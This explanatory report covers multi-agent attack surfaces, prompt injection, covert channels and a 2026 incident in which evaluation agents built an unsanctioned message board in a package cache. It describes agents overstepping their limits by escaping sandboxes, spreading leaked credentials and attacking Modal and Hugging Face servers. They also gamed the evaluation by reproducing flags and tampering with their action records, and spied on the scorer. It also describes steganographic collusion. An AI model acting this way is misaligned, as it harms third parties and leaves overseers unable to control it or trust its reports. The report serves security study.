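# How AI Agents That Open Their Own Communication Channels Change the Attack Surface

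## Agents, sandboxes and attack surfaces

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board that the company had never provided. This is according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The messages were a security problem because OpenAI relied on isolation to limit what each agent could do. The agents pooled discoveries and computing power across separate runs, which let them do far more than any single agent could, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

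Agents can also connect in ways their operators never arranged, such as through shared files or public websites. This complicates the work of security engineers, who protect a system by listing the routes into and out of it and guarding each one. A system with few enough routes to list in full helps show what such a list contains and the assumptions behind it.

### An office with three agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, lists an agent's minimum components as one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to its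 tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance issued jointly with allied cyber agencies, also lists external data, memory and planning workflows.

These parts work in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes out the next action, and the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the updated record and chooses another action, so nobody writes the sequence of actions in advance.

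Suppose an office selling laboratory equipment runs three agents. The mail-reading agent goes through the shared inbox, sends replies, and saves customers' bug reports about the ordering website in a shared folder. The database agent answers questions about customers and orders by writing database queries, and once a month it runs a few Python scripts to draw sales charts. The coding agent maintains the website. It reads the bug reports, edits a copy of the code, runs tests, and submits its changes to a repository, where a person approves each one before it goes live.

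A tool is anything the scaffolding will run when the model outputs a call to it. A permission is what the surrounding systems then allow, which can easily differ from what the tool can do. The mail agent has a tool for sending messages, and the mail server lets it write to any address. The database agent's query tool could in principle change any record, but its account can write only to the order notes, though it can read every table. The coding agent has a shell, which amounts to thousands of tools, but it runs under an account that can access only a copy of the website's code. An agent's reach depends on both its tools and its permissions, so a harmless-looking tool with administrator permissions can do more damage than a shell with almost none.

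Suppose a customer emails to ask about a centrifuge they ordered. The mail agent has no database password, so it passes the question to the database agent, which finds the order and reports that it left the warehouse on Tuesday. The mail agent then replies to the customer. This is delegation, in which one agent hands a task to another, often along with some of its permissions. Here delegating also gives the mail agent access to any order that the database agent will look up for it. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, list the way tool permissions pass along chains of delegation as one reason security frameworks written for ordinary software fit multi-agent systems badly.

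Two or more agents whose actions can affect one another form a multi-agent system. The definition in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes agents that interact only by modifying a shared environment. In the office, the mail agent sends its questions directly to the database agent and reaches the coding agent through files in the shared folder. The office manager set up both links and made the folder read-only for the coding agent, so that agent cannot send anything to the other two.

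### Sandboxes and egress rules

Coding agents regularly run code that nobody has checked, so organizations keep them in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to stop an agent's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They execute the actions a model requests and restrict both the code it can run and that code's effects on the outside world.

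A sandbox with no connections would be of little use to a programmer, since most software depends on packages of code that other people publish. The usual compromise is to control outbound network access (egress) separately from what happens inside the sandbox. In the design described in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents had a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, while separate controls governed the network. Some workloads ran without internet access, and others had limited browsing or package installation. Packages came from internal mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of public packages, so the sandboxes did not have to contact the public registries themselves. The designers were worried about uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network.

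The office does the same on a small scale. The coding agent's sandbox can read the shared folder and contact two servers, the code repository and a package mirror. A firewall drops all other traffic. When the agent installs a package, it requests the package from the mirror, which downloads a copy from the internet and stores it if it doesn't already have one. The database agent's charting scripts run in a separate sandbox that can contact the database and the same mirror. Neither sandbox can connect to the internet directly, but the mirror they share can.

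### Prompt injection

The mail agent's job is to read what strangers send, and no egress rule changes that. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it and words the text so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the body of the email together, as text, and has to infer from wording and context which parts are instructions, which it can get wrong. A keyword filter that sorts mail into folders is not vulnerable to prompt injection because it does not follow instructions in the mail.

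An email about a late delivery might also contain a paragraph addressed to "the assistant handling this inbox", asking it to forward the last twenty customer addresses to an outside mailbox. If the mail agent complies, it requests the addresses from the database agent. The database agent supplies them because it answers any question from the mail agent, and the mail server delivers the message because the mail agent may write to anyone. Nguyen and colleagues call this "policy-level remote code execution", in which an attacker who steers the model's choices can use its tools without finding a flaw in any of them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and adds that each tool, data source and memory an agent relies on can introduce its own vulnerabilities.

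### How security engineers define the attack surface

NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally for Windows, and he and two colleagues used it to compare seven versions of the operating system. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced their ad hoc method with a general definition, and *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is the later journal version.

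Manadhata and colleagues observed that in many past attacks, the attacker used a system's resources to send data into the system or receive data from it. The attack surface consists of the resources that an attacker can use in this way.

Entry points are the parts of a program that receive data from outside. An entry point is direct if it takes the data from a user, a stored file or another system, and indirect if another part of the same program passes it the data. A web server's login page is a direct entry point, and the authentication module behind it is an indirect one. If the office is treated as one system, the mail agent's inbox reader is a direct entry point and the database agent's query tool is an indirect one, since words from a stranger's email can end up in a query. Exit points are the parts that send data out, directly or indirectly, such as a routine that writes to a log file.

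In this definition, channels are the means by which a user or another system connects to the program, such as a network socket. For agents, the term has a wider sense, and a communication channel is any route through which one agent's writing or actions can reach another agent and change its behavior. Manadhata and colleagues would class the office's shared folder as data, but it is also a communication channel because the mail agent writes to it and the coding agent reads from it.

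The last category is untrusted data items, such as files, cookies and database records. They persist between runs of the program, and an attacker can access them as well as the program that reads or writes them. An attacker can therefore act without ever connecting to the program, for example by writing to a file that the program will read later.

Manadhata and colleagues weighed the damage an attacker could do with each of these resources against the effort of gaining access to it, because a simple count would mislead. A routine that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than one that runs with few. A large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws a system has with less effort and do more harm, but it does not show that the system has many flaws. The metric leaves out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from by-products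 of a computation, such as its timing.

Indirect entry points are hard to trace even in ordinary software. When Manadhata and colleagues measured two mail servers and two file-transfer programs, they could find no tool to trace automatically how data passed through the code, so their figures are underestimates. Tracing is harder with an agent. The mail agent's model sends a stranger's sentence to the database only sometimes, depending on the sentence's content, and no line of code specifies that transfer.

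The classical definition also assumes an attacker, but NIST's notice on agents lists the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten a system, for example by doing its task as literally stated but in a way its operator did not want. For agents, it makes sense to widen the definition of the attack surface to all the points where someone or something untrusted, which may include the office's own coding agent, can put data into a system, take data out or cause an action.

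### What a review of the office would list

Security teams usually draw up the list before a system goes into service, in an exercise called threat modelling. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends at minimum a data flow diagram, with arrows showing what data moves between components and by what protocol. The team marks the diagram with trust boundaries, the lines between areas that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two virtual machines. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication, and the team may have to treat the data they carry as untrusted. The team then asks what an attacker could do at each point, so that it can deal with the threats before the product ships.

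OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, from the archived wiki of a web-security foundation, works through a threat model of a college library's website. It lists the site's entry points, from the encrypted web port that serves every page to the login function and the search page, and notes who may use each one, from anonymous visitors to librarians. It also lists what is worth attacking, from borrowers' personal data to the ability to run code on the server. Finally, it records assumptions about the site's surroundings, including that the web server sits behind a firewall that admits only encrypted traffic.

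The same exercise for the office might produce this:

| Agent | Entry points | Exit points | Channels | Untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading | Reading mail and attachments; receiving answers from the database agent | Sending replies; saving bug reports; questioning the database agent | Mail server connection; link to the database agent | Stored mail and attachments |
| Database | Receiving questions from the mail agent; reading records; installing packages | Returning answers; writing order notes; requesting packages | Link to the mail agent; database connection; package mirror connection | Names, addresses and comments that customers typed; packages |
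| Coding | Reading bug reports; reading the repository; installing packages | Submitting code changes; requesting packages | Folder access; repository connection; package mirror connection | Bug reports; packages |

Trust boundaries run between the internet and the inbox, between the mail agent and the database agent, and around each sandbox. The reviewers can use the table and the diagram to trace the consequences of an attack. A stranger's email can influence a database query, because the mail agent passes questions on to the database agent. A malicious bug report can mislead the coding agent, which might then write bad code that the person who approves changes has to catch. The damage should not spread to the database agent and the customer records, because no arrow on the diagram leads there from the coding agent's sandbox. The table lists the package mirror as a software supplier in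 two rows.

So the review's most reassuring finding depends on the continued absence of an arrow. Reviewers do know that systems change, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older guide, tells teams to repeat the exercise as an application evolves to meet new business requirements. But people make changes of that kind, as when a developer adds a feature and the team revisits the diagram. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* attributes the method's success with conventional software to trust boundaries that stay more or less where the designers put them, whereas an agent system's boundaries depend on what the model does while it runs. The office review assumes that the listed channels are the only ones in use until somebody changes the design.

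## What counts as a new communication channel

The package mirror holds a record of what both sandboxes have requested, but the office review treated it only as a source of software. Suppose the database agent's charting scripts request an obscure plotting library on Monday, and the mirror lets anyone list its stored packages. On Tuesday the coding agent can see that someone requested that library. Whether this makes the mirror a communication channel depends on what the coding agent does with the information.

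### The four parts

A communication channel needs a writer, a medium, a reader and an effect. The writer is an agent whose action leaves a trace. The medium holds or carries the trace, such as a network connection, a file or a list of stored packages. The reader is a different agent that can observe the trace, and the effect is a change in what the reader does because of the trace.

Agent A has a channel to agent B through a medium M if A can choose between two actions that leave M in different states, m₁ and m₂, and B would act differently depending on which state it found. A language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so "act differently" means that P(b | m₁) ≠ P(b | m₂) for at least one action b, with everything else held equal. A channel from A to B can exist even if B has no way to answer.

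Agents can meet this test without using words or intending to communicate. If the coding agent sees the plotting library and adopts it for the website because somebody in the office already relies on it, the database agent has influenced the coding agent through the mirror. There is no channel if the mirror's contents make no difference to what the coding agent does.

If the definition didn't require an agent as the writer, it would cover every input an agent receives. A customer's complaint changes what the mail agent does and may carry a prompt injection, but threat modellers already list it as an entry point for outsiders. If the definition didn't require a reader, it would cover every temporary file and log entry, far more than a team could review. If it didn't require a medium, any two agents that behave alike would seem to be in contact, and engineers would have nothing to inspect or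 block.

The effect is harder to check than the other parts, but without that requirement any two agents with internet access would have a channel through every public page they can both open. The test requires only that B *could* act differently, so an agent that ignores ninety-nine messages and obeys the hundredth had a channel from the start.

A channel is new when agents start using it and the system's designers did not list it, though the underlying connection may be much older. In the office, for example, the manager connected both sandboxes to the mirror on the first day.

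### Approval, route and purpose

A sanctioned channel is one that the operator provided or approved for communication between agents. For example, OpenAI trains its frontier models to use a collaboration tool that lets a model launch a few sub-agents, divide a task among them and exchange information. Approval covers a particular use, so agents can create an unsanctioned channel from systems they are allowed to use for other purposes. When OpenAI's agents first left notes for one another in a package cache, they used credentials the company had given them for installing packages.

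In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. AISI had approved the internet access but classed this use of it as unsanctioned.

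Channels can also be direct or shared. A direct channel delivers a message to a particular agent, as when the mail agent questions the database agent. A shared channel is a service or store that several agents can write to and read from. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of how people build agent systems, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) warn that a compromised agent can talk its peers into accepting an error in direct conversation, while a single piece of bad data in a shared environment can reach every agent that reads from it. Direct messages also need an address, so the sender has to know that the recipient exists. Agents that communicate through a shared channel don't need to know about each other or run at the same time.

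The remaining difference is whether anyone built the resource to carry messages. A channel is covert if it uses a resource that wasn't meant for communication, whether or not the agents try to hide it. Agents that write to one another through a package cache have therefore made a covert channel, while agents that use GitHub's comment pages have not. Some cases fall in between. Wibowo and Polyzos describe frameworks in which a manager agent calls a worker agent as a software tool, so instructions travel inside function-call arguments, where a monitor that reads only the chat logs will miss them.

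These properties can combine in most ways:

| Channel | Approval | Route | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail agent questions the database agent | Sanctioned | Direct | Built for messages |
| Two agents, with permission, claim jobs by creating empty files | Sanctioned | Shared medium | Repurposed |
| Agents leave one another messages on GitHub | Unsanctioned | Shared medium | Built for messages |
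| Agents leave one another notes in a package cache | Unsanctioned | Shared medium | Repurposed |

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were studying repurposed channels half a century before AI agents could use them. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program, which he called a service, on private data without it passing that data to the program's owner. Access controls alone cannot solve this, because the service must read the data to do its work. A leak is also harder to notice than a wrong answer, since it usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

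Lampson listed seven ways a service can leak data to the service's owner. If the service has memory, it can keep the data until the owner next calls it. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner checks from time to time. It can use the system's facility for sending messages between programs. It can also encode information in the bill, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of bills still leaves a leak of a few bits or tens of bits.

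The other two are subtler. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open, so a service can signal yes or no by holding a file open or closing it. The service can also vary how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, while a second program measures changes in the machine's speed. That signal is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get the information through as long as the service has any effect on performance.

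He sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an outside program can read, soon afterward or much later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are part of the service's normal business. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never intended to transfer information.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since programs depend on the operating system and even its routine services can leak. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. For legitimate and covert channels he added masking, under which the customer determines everything the service puts into them, for example by working out the bill from published prices. The operating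 system must also block every channel it provides, so someone must first list them. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

The service in Lampson's paper has an owner who wants the data and knows where to look for it, whereas an agent's note may reach a reader that found it by chance. Lampson also began by requiring that a confined program keep nothing between calls, but many agents have memory by design. Even a sandbox that operators wipe after every run may share a package cache that they don't wipe.

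### Storage and timing

Later researchers instead divided covert channels themselves into storage and timing channels. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a memo about an early time-sharing operating system, defines a storage covert channel as one that uses a piece of storage, in a broad sense, that one process can set and another can sense regardless of their authorizations. In the classic case, a process fills a table that the whole system shares, and a process with lower authorization learns one bit by checking whether the table is full. In a timing channel, the receiving process learns from when something happens or how long it takes, as with the machine that speeds up and slows down.

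The two kinds of channel differ greatly in how much closing them slows a system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with minimal loss of efficiency, but that closing the rest seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Each program would need a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, and it was unclear whether even this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system.

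The agents in the OpenAI and AISI cases used storage. At OpenAI they wrote notes in files and later in directory names, and at AISI they left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub. Storage suits language models well because the message can be an ordinary English sentence, read later by a recipient who has no prior agreement with the sender. A timing channel needs a sender and a receiver that run at the same time and share a code. It also leaves no file, so investigators cannot tell from the notes they have recovered whether agents ever signal this way.

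Agents have been using storage channels, the kind Lipner considered easier to close. But Lampson had already pointed out that the main difficulty with storage is identifying all the kinds a system provides. Few people would think of a directory name, for example, as a place to store a message.

### How much of the graph exists in advance

An interaction graph shows agents and shared media as points and possible flows of information as arrows. Engineers can use it to check reachability, meaning whether information can get from one point to another, directly or through other points. How much of the graph they can draw in advance depends partly on how the system decides which agent acts next. Wibowo and Polyzos distinguish three degrees of openness.

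In a predefined workflow, developers fix the sequence of steps. A prompt injection that takes over one agent gains only that agent's tools, which limits the damage. Bad data still passes from step to step, because each step treats the previous one's output as trustworthy.

In a dynamic workflow, an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns work to others) chooses the next step while the system runs. If the office manager put an orchestrator in front of the three agents, an engineer could still draw an arrow from the orchestrator to each agent, but the path of each request would depend on what the orchestrator chose. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that a prompt injection aimed at the orchestrator could connect a low-privilege user to a high-privilege agent.

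Emergent flows have no orchestrator. The agents choose how to respond to one another, as in the group-chat mode of AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems. A compromised agent can therefore contact any of its peers, and there is no central point at which to stop it.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) argues more generally that the communication graph of an agent system, unlike that of programs on a conventional operating system, is not known at design time. In Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, administrators control which programs may communicate by using labels fixed at deployment. An orchestrator creates sub-agents whenever its reasoning calls for them, so the graph takes shape only as the system runs. Administrators would need to write rules for whole classes of agents that do not exist yet, and the paper says that no policy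 language for this is available.

This slightly overstates what engineers knew about the older systems. They knew only the authorized part of the graph in advance, and Lampson's file locks and fluctuating load would not have appeared on a design-time graph either. The three degrees of openness have the same limitation because they describe only the connections that a framework provides. OpenAI's evaluation agents had no common workflow, which should have made them more closed than any of the three degrees, but they still shared a package cache. With sub-agents, even the authorized part of the graph can change during a run.

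### Hard cases

The shared cache can serve as a channel before anyone writes a message in it. METR found that OpenAI's agents could notice which packages other agents were installing, because the cache software did not separate one user's activity from another's. One agent noted in its reasoning that the cache contained paths other users had fetched and that this was important. The installing agents were only fetching software, but they still count as writers if their downloads changed what the observer did next, for instance by prompting it to look for other agents. Requiring an intention to communicate would exclude this case, and investigators would have to establish what a model intended before they could call anything a channel. An agent has not received a communication if another user's earlier download made its package arrive faster but did not change what it did next.

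An agent's notes to itself can also become a channel. In reviewing past training runs, OpenAI found agents that wrote notes into shared infrastructure as external memory or to test a system. Other agents came across the notes and sometimes inferred that they were not alone and could use the service to collaborate. A note that only its author returns to is memory, but it becomes a channel once another agent can find it and would act on it. This distinction requires a rule for telling agents apart. The practical rule is to treat two runs with separate tasks and separate records as two agents, even if they use the same model. A note that one run leaves for its own later use may therefore be a message to another agent.

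An orchestrator that creates a sub-agent opens a direct channel to it, and the task description is the first message. The channel is new, but it is sanctioned if the operator approved the creation of sub-agents. Lampson's transitivity rule suggests checking that the sub-agent is under the same restrictions as its parent. If the office's coding agent could create a helper with an internet connection outside its sandbox, the coding agent could reach the internet through that helper.

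Two copies of a model can act alike without any channel between them. On July 9, 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Later that night a second agent gained the same access, and OpenAI says it did so independently. If that is right, the second agent would have gained access even if the company had switched off the first one that morning. Copies with the same training that face the same obstacle will often try the same thing, which looks much like coordination from outside. An investigator needs a record of what the second agent read to tell the difference.

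When a training run rewards an agent for some trick, every later agent built from the updated model may start out inclined to use it. The four-part definition requires a reader, and the later agents do not read about the trick anywhere, so this does not count as a channel. That exclusion seems right for mapping connections between running agents, but it means that closing every channel would not stop tricks from spreading through training.

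Finally, an agent may read a web page that another agent wrote months earlier. The definition covers this because it sets no time limit, and Lampson's storage channels also included data that somebody reads "at some later time". The GitHub messages at AISI included instructions for reusing accounts and other material that their author had left behind, and later agents found and used them, all within four days. After a few months, the operator may have shut down the agent that wrote the page and forgotten the project, and the agent that reads it may belong to a different company.

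This definition is broad. If an agent relies on an article about centrifuges that another agent wrote, the article is a channel between them. As agents write more of the web, nobody will be able to list every such page. A reviewer can still record that an agent reads public pages that other agents may have written, and draw one arrow for all of them in a diagram.

### Opening a channel and colluding

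Agents can open a channel without colluding, which means coordinating, usually in secret, toward something their operators or another party would not accept. An agent that saves a note for its own use has nobody to collude with. OpenAI says communication between agents is not inherently problematic. According to METR, some agents on the package-cache message board worked together without permission but were trying to solve their assigned tasks in the intended way.

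Agents can also collude through a channel they already have. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues illustrate this with two malicious agents that share a message board with a human user while an overseer watches. The agents use steganography, hiding messages inside innocuous-looking posts, to plan how to deceive the user. Wibowo and Polyzos describe the result as a covert channel laid over an official one, and in a sense it is, since the choice of words in a post was never meant to carry a second message. They judged that the models of the time could not yet collude this way consistently. The hidden messages would add no new arrow to the interaction graph, because the agents could already reach each other through the board, but the overseer could no longer understand everything that passes between them.

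Removing a shared cache would therefore not stop the two agents on the message board. A monitor that looks for conspiracies would not flag an agent's note to itself in that cache, but other agents could still read the note, and an attacker could perhaps rewrite it.

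## The message boards that agents built in 2026

By May 2026, two months before the incident that made the practice public, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. OpenAI ran Artifactory inside its research network so that sandboxed agents could install software. OpenAI's technical report covers the agents' activity from April to July. METR's investigation, which included a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concentrates on July 7 to 13 and gives far more detail about what the agents wrote.

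### From a stray file to a board

OpenAI gives two starting points. Its table of key events begins on April 20, when an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to Artifactory, but OpenAI does not explain what the file was for. Its narrative begins on May 8, when an agent without internet access needed documents from Google Drive to fill in a spreadsheet. The agent attempted server-side request forgery, which means tricking a server into sending requests on someone else's behalf. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file in Artifactory. OpenAI does not describe either file as a message.

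An agent posted the first message on May 12. It needed a protein database file it could not reach and reasoned that an agent in another environment might have a copy, so it saved a note to Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents probing Artifactory found notes like this one and added their own requests. The shared credentials they used to install packages also let them write files, so they could post without exploiting any vulnerability.

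It is less clear when the notes became a two-way exchange. According to OpenAI, agents that reached the internet through Artifactory on May 26 relied partly on information from the board. Yet its event table lists the first confirmed two-way message on June 17, on a second copy of Artifactory, and the first explicit sharing of a request-forgery technique on June 26. Both could be right if the May agents found hints in one-way notes and worked out the technique themselves, but OpenAI does not say what they learned from the board.

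On June 26, an agent exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials and became its administrator. The agent's transcript, which METR read, shows it finding a message board that other agents had built from "properties", the descriptive labels attached to stored items, instead of plain files. Over the following week, agents used their administrator access to run commands on the Artifactory server and shared commands, results and credentials on the board. The traffic grew so heavy that Artifactory went down on July 4. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI also stopped giving new workloads the shared credentials.

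### The board of July 8

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, some for days. Most of the agents on the new board used an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was running. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

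The agents could still create folders in one of Artifactory's caches, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. One agent discovered this while looking for a way to cheat on its task, and made some test folders to see what else it could use them for. About seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the same copy of Artifactory. It realized that it could ask them for help by putting a request in a folder's name. In its first message, it briefly explained why it was stuck and ended with "SEEK_IDEA".

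OpenAI's report dates the first write to the board to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while METR's puts the first message at about 23:00. OpenAI probably counted the first test folder, which was created about seven hours before the first message. METR also found a smaller board, active by 17:00, where agents stored messages as the names of nonexistent web pages. The agent that started the main board did not know about the smaller one. When replies began to arrive, it did not fully realize that its own message had prompted them, and it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

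Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on July 10 and 11. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were still a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

Counting the messages and files takes some reconstruction, because folder names are short and agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of them. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, nearly all of them fragments of files. METR identified 63,363 separate messages and 5,161 files from that week, and thinks the entries it could not classify contain a few thousand more messages. OpenAI estimates that this one board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. Agents also shared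 files through an outside storage service and through datasets on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data.

### Handles, mailboxes and signatures

At first, every agent that opened the board saw the same enormous list of folder names, with nothing to show who had written each one. The agents gradually developed conventions to deal with this. They began their messages with "zz", apparently because the tool they used to read the cache sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages appeared above the ordinary contents. They also gave themselves handles, often based on their task numbers. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841.

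METR counted how often the agents used each convention in the week to July 13. It matched patterns in the text to do so, and one message can appear in several rows:

| Convention | Purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted messages | Asking or answering a particular agent | 24,778 |
| Mailboxes | Keeping messages for one agent or topic in one folder | 19,504 |
| Files | Sending programs, notes and data | 5,161 |
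| Coordination messages | Dividing up work and avoiding clashes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | Recording when agents' containers restarted | 1,547 |
| Signed messages | Proving that the same agent wrote two messages | 429 |

Mailboxes took two attempts to catch on. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder for its own replies and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble with the length of the main list and made itself an inbox, apparently without having seen the earlier folder. An agent with the same task started using that inbox and created its own. Later that day, another agent looked inside a third agent's inbox, noted that an inbox would be quicker to read than the main list, and created one that eventually held 124 entries.

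The files included working software. Agents encoded each file as text, divided the text among folder names, and wrote scripts to send and reassemble the files. METR found 5,855 files on the board, including some from after July 13, and could decode 4,489 of them. Most were compressed archives, but hundreds were Python or JavaScript programs. An agent that found something useful could therefore send others a ready-made tool rather than a description to work from.

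Some agents also started giving others work. On the morning of July 9, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The successor posted hundreds of assignments, at first about a fifth of all those on the board. By July 11 its share had fallen to around 5%, as other coordinators became more active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the successor, sometimes through several rounds of delegation. OpenAI had not appointed a coordinator or intended these agents to work together.

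The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. In one team, one agent owned a modified program that the team had placed in Artifactory's cache, and only the owner was allowed to write to the cache. The program disappeared and the owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the program when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

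But nothing enforced these rules. Another agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. A third posted a HOLD and later found that somebody had overwritten its work anyway.

One agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for permission to use it. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. METR gives the objector's handle as 38148C, which suggests it was the same agent that gave the board leaked Hugging Face credentials.

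Digital signatures came last. For the board's first four days, anything that could write to it could have posted instructions under any agent's name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake and triggered an action nobody wanted. Another agent then introduced signatures. An agent publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret, and anyone can use the published key to check that later messages came from whoever holds the secret one. At least 19 agents published keys by the end of the day. The scheme could not show who had first claimed a name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

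### How one agent's find became everyone's access

Within an hour of the first message, an agent posted that the flags for all the ExploitGym tasks probably came from a formula that agents could reproduce. Another agent later extracted the real flag for its task and confirmed that it matched the formula's output. Any agent reading the board could then produce the correct flag without attempting its task.

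According to METR, the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a second check would examine how each agent had obtained its flag. This mistaken belief had spread on the board along with the formula, and hundreds of agents spent the following days working on ways to fool a check that OpenAI did not run. Some tampered with the records of their own actions.

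These projects let agents learn things that no agent could have learned alone. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never watch the scorer run. Several agents that were about to finish left behind small programs to report to the board when the scorer ran. Most failed or revealed little, but on July 11 one captured the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that left that program had already stopped, but agents still on the board could use the report.

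The board also widened the agents' access to other companies' systems. According to OpenAI, at 03:32 on July 9 an agent posted a key and instructions for breaking into a customer's program on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company. Five hours later, agents were running their own code there, which gave them a computer outside OpenAI's network with open access to the internet. Modal says the break-in did not compromise its own platform.

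That same morning, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of other agents' attempts at similar tasks. It asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. About a day later, at 09:41 on July 10, the agent 38148c found some that users had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials, all with read and write access. METR mentions only two that worked. Neither explains the difference in its report, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own.

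The leaked credentials did not immediately set off a mass attack. For the rest of July 10, some agents requested access to private datasets and tried to create accounts, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots. At about 04:40 on July 11, 38148c uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw to make a Hugging Face server return its own files. A second agent reproduced the attack and posted its method. By 05:04, credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems were also on the board.

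The share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack then rose quickly, from about 20% to more than 90%. METR bases the higher figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Just after 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and it soon became one of the coordinators. METR estimates that by then about 60% of what agents were posting was about the attack.

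About 700 agents took part. METR counted them by having an AI model read the transcripts and mark any activity that clearly served the attack, including web searches for credentials. Some of the 700 may have helped only briefly, and many never broke into anything themselves. One GPT-5.6 agent, for instance, took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

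The attack created another channel when agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face to send commands to the servers they had broken into and collect the results. An agent in a separate evaluation found four files of results there and read them without connecting to the servers. The agents were then sharing information through a medium that OpenAI did not own and could not have wiped.

### The outcome

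OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. The agents obtained production credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's clusters. They also submitted a change to a private repository, but it never became part of Hugging Face's software. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

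The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large group of agents had stopped at once. The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. METR thinks some outside process killed them, but it does not know what or why. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

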